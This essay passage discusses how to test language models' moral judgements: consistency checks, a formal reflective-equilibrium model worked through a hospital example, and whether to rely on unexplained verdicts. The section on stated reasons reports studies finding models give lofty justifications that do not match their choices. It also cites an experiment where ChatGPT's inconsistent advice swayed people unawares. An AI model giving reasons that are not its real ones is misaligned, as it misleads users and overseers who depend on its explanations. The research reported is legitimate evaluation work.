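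Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something like human intuition instead of deliberation. Their experiment shows that the models stopped responding to the number of lives, but not why. The larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one, so the problem may shrink as models improve. For now, a hospital that has tested a model on typed notes can't assume it will behave the same way when given camera images.

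Testers can also check a model's rankings for cycles like Condorcet's. A model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness should also rank honesty above fairness. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this test to Llama 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, so the researchers left out Claude, which doesn't provide them, and ran the others without step-by-step reasoning. Models might do better or worse with such reasoning.

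A model could pass every consistency test and still be wrong, since "always do what the richest person wants" is a consistent rule. Training for consistency does not guarantee stability either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training models on moral dilemmas that had passed an automated logic check, including many from *Les Misérables*. According to its subtitle, rewarding models for their own moral arguments made them "decisive but pliable".

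### Whether the reasons are the real ones

A grader can judge the reasons given in an answer without knowing whether they influenced the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' explanations by stages of moral development, which run roughly from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a much lower stage. The explanations also had almost the same profile across six quite different dilemmas, whereas people's reasoning varies more with the case. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites studies in which models' stated positions differed from their decisions.

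Testers can check a model's stated reason by removing it. If a model recommends accepting the patient's refusal because she understands the danger, they can change the notes so that she is delirious and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same and the model gives a new reason for it, her understanding probably didn't produce the first verdict. If the recommendation changes, her understanding had some influence, but the test doesn't show how much weight it deserved.

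### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the method Rawls called working from both ends. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it in *Reflective equilibrium*, people start with their views on a subject, try to capture them in a few principles, and adjust the views and the principles to each other until they fit. The starting views can be about particular cases or general matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these views are judgements the person actually holds, while principles are attempts to represent the person's outlook.

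This may sound too vague to program, but Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, managed it. Their model contains a fixed list of sentences, a record of which ones follow from which, the person's current views, and a theory made up of one or more principles from the list. It gives each combination of views and theory a score:

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

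Each of the three measures equals 1 − x², where x is a penalty:

- **Account** is how well the theory fits the current views. The penalty adds 1 for each view that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each thing the theory implies on which the person has no view. It then divides by the number of sentences.
- **Systematicity** rewards theories that do a lot with few principles. The penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from them.
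- **Faithfulness** is how far the person has kept their original views. The penalty is the number they have dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences.

One of their examples has seven sentences with no particular meaning, but they could be about a hospital:

1. Staff should always follow the patient's wishes.
2. Staff should always do whatever makes survival most likely.
3. They shouldn't photograph a patient who objects.
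4. They should accept a refusal of life-saving antibiotics.
5. They should give those antibiotics to a patient who asks for them.
6. They should stop a dangerously ill patient from leaving.
7. They should treat an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 but contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 but contradicts 4. A nurse begins by accepting sentences 3 to 7, with no view on 1 or 2. The program alternately picks the best theory for her current views and the best views for the current theory:

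| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes sentences 2 and 3 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 2 | She accepts 2 and rejects 1 and 4 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | The theory drops 3 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | She no longer has a view on 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

After that nothing improves the score, so the process stops. The nurse first thought that staff should accept the patient's refusal, and she now thinks they shouldn't. But at step 1, a theory consisting of sentences 1 and 7 would have scored the same, and the program chose between the two at random. If it had chosen the other theory, she would have concluded that staff should always follow the patient's wishes, again with a score of 0.992. The same starting views can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, and the method gives no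 reason to prefer either.

Changing the weights can also change the result. If faithfulness counted for 0.12 and systematicity for 0.53, the nurse would keep her view about photographs. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to set these weights and point out that most earlier discussions of the method ignored this problem.

In 500 simulations with random starting views, the process reached the highest possible score 95% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it also reached full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all of the person's views and nothing else. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later ran simulations with a much wider range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the model performs, because the results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.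 Larger examples are also harder to compute, because a person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence. There are 2,187 possible sets of views for seven sentences and over 200 trillion for thirty.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Getting the members to converge on a small number of equilibria was still surprisingly difficult.

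Testers could run the same process on a language model's verdicts instead of the nurse's views. If a few principles accounted for most of the verdicts, people could read those principles and argue about them, which they can't do with the model's billions of parameters. If no short list worked, the model might be inconsistent, or the particularists might be right that no such list exists, and the test couldn't tell which. Passing wouldn't show that the model's values were good, because a model that shared the values of a coherent Caligula would pass easily.

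### Relying on a verdict you can't follow

Suppose a model does well on all of these tests and then recommends forcing the drug on the patient, for reasons the nurse doesn't understand. She shouldn't ignore the recommendation just because she can't trace it through the model's arithmetic. She can't trace a colleague's opinion through his brain either, and she gives doses that she trusts a pharmacist to have worked out. But the hospital can compare the pharmacist's doses with what happened to the patients. It can't check the model's recommendation the same way, because if the patient survives the injection, that shows the drug worked, but not that the staff were right to force it on the patient.

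The nurse can often check the argument in the model's output, even if she could never have thought of it. The output might include the claim that the patient accepted the drug at noon just after her daughter threatened to stop visiting. The nurse can ask the patient about this and decide for herself whether it matters. If she confirms the claim and finds the argument convincing, she has much less need to trust the model.

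She should still be careful, because a well-written argument can persuade her even if it is unsound. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. The advice shifted people's judgements more than they realised.

If she can't follow the argument at all, she has only the model's record of matching people's judgements about other cases. How much that record justifies depends on what she would do with the verdict. If the model outputs "forbidden" without an explanation and the patient can safely wait, she has good reason to stop and ask a doctor, since a false alarm would mean a delay of a few minutes. But an unexplained "required" is a poor reason to hold a competent patient down, because a mistake would be a serious and irreversible wrong.

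The patient also has a claim to an explanation. Talat and colleagues argue that a model trained on many people's judgements makes it unclear who is responsible for its verdicts, because none of those people reached the verdict or knows about it. They note that some legal systems let people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights. If the nurse can tell the patient only that the model recommended the injection, the patient hasn't been given any reasons that they could challenge.
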